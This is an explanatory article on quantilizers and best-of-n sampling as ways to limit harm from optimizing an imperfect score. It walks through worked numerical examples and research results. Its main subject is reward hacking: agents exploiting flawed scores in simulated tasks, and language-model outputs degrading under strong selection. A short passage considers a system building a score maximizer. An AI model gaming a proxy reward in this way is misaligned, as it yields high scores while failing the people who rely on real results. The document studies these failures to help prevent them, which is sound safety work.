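A smaller q gives a higher score but allows more harm. In the stock-market example, suppose a crash does 500 points of harm that the estimated profit leaves out. With this harm subtracted, the trader averages 4.4 points. A quantilizer averages 10.9 with q = 0.1 and −26.5 with q = 0.01, and the system that picks the highest-scoring option gets −400.

Here q = 0.1 is the best choice, but an engineer would need to know how much hidden harm the trader does on average to calculate that. If the options' scores barely differ, imitation is best, because selecting more strictly adds risk for almost no gain.

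### Where the guarantee is weak

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in ten. Engineers also rarely have the true distribution. They usually have recordings of what people did, and a model that imitates those recordings may make mistakes the people never made.

A quantilizer may also achieve very little, since the proof limits only the harm. To find a plan that people would think of once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. The upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 1,000, which is meaningless because no probability exceeds 1. MIRI acknowledges that settling for good rather than extraordinary strategies reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

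Carey shows that the guarantee can also fail when people do good that the score doesn't capture. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 10 points and the other half a hidden harm of 10 points, so the average is zero. If the harmful half has the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always does 10 points of harm. If the hidden benefits have a known upper limit, a weaker guarantee remains. If neither the hidden benefits nor the hidden harms have a limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers the assumption of no limits the right one for a fully general autonomous system, whose actions could have complicated effects far into the future.

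#### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. At q = 0.5, each choice can double an option's probability, so ten independent choices can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. For example, suppose people choose left or right with equal probability and left always scores higher. The quantilizer then goes left every time. If going left ten times in a row causes a disaster, the quantilizer raises the probability of that disaster from 1 in 1,024 to 1.

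This multiplication matters when the harm comes from a combination of choices, such as many small purchases that together corner a market. If each choice does its own separate harm, the total is at most twice the base total at q = 0.5, however many choices there are. Even so, a long series of choices makes a rare disaster likely. If one choice in 10,000 leads to disaster, a million choices would cause about 100 disasters, while the people in the original example would cause about one.

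An engineer can avoid the multiplication by ranking whole plans instead of single steps and choosing once at random among the plans. The limit is then 1/q for the whole plan, but the system must be much less selective at each step. To keep ten independent choices within an overall factor of 2, q must be at least 0.93 for each, so the system can reject only the worst 7% of options. A related method chooses a whole policy and penalizes it according to how much more often it reaches any situation than the base policy does. This method assumes that total harm is the sum of separate harms from each situation.

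#### Delegating to a maximizer

A system that only has to do well enough might build a second system that maximizes the score, because that is an effective way to do well enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base distribution gives that option a very low probability. The 1/q limit applies to this option as to any other, so the argument holds only if people would almost never build such a system themselves. The argument is weaker now that people routinely hand work to AI agents.

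### Tests in simulated tasks

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that moves between situations, a few of which give a falsely high reward. The agent explores until it has seen every situation, then picks one at random among those with a reward above a set level and stays there. If 99 of those rewards are genuine and one is false, it ends up with the false one 1% of the time. If the false reward were the highest, an agent that goes to the highest reward would end up with it every time. However, visiting every situation is safe only if none does lasting damage.

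Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In Mountain Car, a car had to climb out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's normal one, but the real goal included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. For each task, the quantilizer ranked recordings of human play by score and learned to imitate only the top fraction.

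Programs that maximized the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the real goal. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is disappointing because the theory offered a guarantee only for that task. Quantilizers may have done worse because keeping only the best recordings leaves less to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

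### Taking the best of n answers

Developers of language models already use a method with a similar guarantee, called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is trained to predict something like how much people would prefer an answer, so its scores are imperfect.

Best-of-n can choose an answer only if it is among the n samples. The chance of that is at most n times the answer's chance of appearing in a single sample, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. It therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

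Best-of-n is less selective than a quantilizer with the same limit. With n = 10, the chosen answer comes from the top tenth of the model's answers only 65% of the time, and its average position is the 91st percentile. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth and averages the 95th percentile. A comment on *Explained simply: quantilizers*, another forum post, recommends best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. It also suggests picking at random from the best few samples. If a program draws 100 answers and picks one of the top 10 at random, the limit is again tenfold, because each answer in the top 10 has a 10% chance of being picked.

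Drawing more samples gives diminishing returns, even with a perfect reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simple model in which true quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 answers is then 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 therefore slightly more than doubles the benefit, but raises the limit on harm a hundredfold.

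#### An average distance is not enough

Developers who train a model on a reward model's scores often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance with KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. This average can be small even when the probability of one answer has changed enormously.

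Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL divergence for best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula many researchers had treated as exact. For n = 2, this bound is 0.19. Suppose training makes a one-in-a-million answer appear 1% of the time and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The divergence is 0.08, less than half the best-of-2 bound, yet that answer is 10,000 times as likely. Best-of-2 could at most have doubled its probability. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found reward hacking, meaning high scores with poor real results, despite a penalty on KL divergence when the reward model's errors had heavy tails.

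### When more selection makes answers worse

Best-of-n can improve answers when n is small and ruin them when n is large. Suppose answers are ranked from 0 to 1 by score, and each answer's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worthless answers that the reward model overrates. A single random answer has an average quality of 0.45. The best of 4 averages 0.62, the best of 10 averages 0.52, and the best of 50 averages only 0.07, because a group of 50 nearly always contains a worthless answer that scores highest.

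A quantilizer with q = 0.25 averages 0.68 in this example, which is better than best-of-4, which has the same limit on harm. But with q = 0.02 it scores zero, because all the answers it can choose from are worthless. Random choice protects against bad options only if they are rare compared with q.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n answers changes direction at most once as n grows. They call reward hacking "inevitable", but their theorem also allows quality to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. Whether quality peaks depends on the reward model's errors.

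#### Softer random selection

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from a model, multiplies their scores by a setting λ, turns the results into probabilities with softmax and uses those to pick one answer at random. With λ = 0, every answer drawn is equally likely to be picked, and with a very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring answer. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 2, an answer with the top score is about 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one with the bottom score. With n = 50, the method can then make an answer at most about 6.6 times as likely as it was under the original model, compared with up to 50 times for ordinary best-of-n.

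Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries that a small language model had written for one prompt. They treated one set of scores as the true quality and altered a copy to make a flawed score, which was accurate except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the flawed score was misleading for only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

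They also trained reward models on simulated preferences and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model provided the "true" quality and the preferences, and in some experiments they reversed or otherwise corrupted 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n grew, but a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. In others, the reward model was so bad that the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores its scores.

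However, choosing a smaller n also avoided the decline. In the example with 5% worthless answers, soft best-of-50 with λ = 2 averages about 0.55, much better than ordinary best-of-50. But best-of-4 averages 0.62, with a tighter limit on harm and far less computation. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting less strongly, whether or not the final choice is random.

Khalaf and colleagues also tried making the number of samples random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number from a Poisson distribution and adds one so that there is always at least one answer. It closely approximates the best possible trade-off between the reward model's score and KL divergence, with only one setting to adjust. True quality still falls when the average number of samples is too high, so the method doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself.

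To find the right setting for any of these methods, their program HedgeTune needs some answers for which both the reward model's score and the true quality are known. A developer could estimate true quality with a more expensive judge, but that judge may have flaws too. Without such a check, the developer can't tell where true quality peaks.

#### Cutting off low scores

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a method closer to a quantilizer. The method never picks answers that score below a threshold, and it weights the others in proportion to how far their scores exceed the threshold. A quantilizer would instead multiply the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor.

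For example, suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and their scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A setting, β, controls how cautious the method is. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, so the method picks the answer scoring 0.6 a quarter of the time and the one scoring 0.8 three quarters of the time. No answer's probability more than triples. A larger β lowers the threshold and spreads the choice over more answers.

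All these methods need a base model that has a reasonable chance of giving a good answer, a condition that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls coverage. The model must also have a very low chance of giving a harmful answer to the particular question asked. A model that is safe on ordinary questions may have a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to a malicious one. With n = 20, the guarantee then allows a harmful answer every time.
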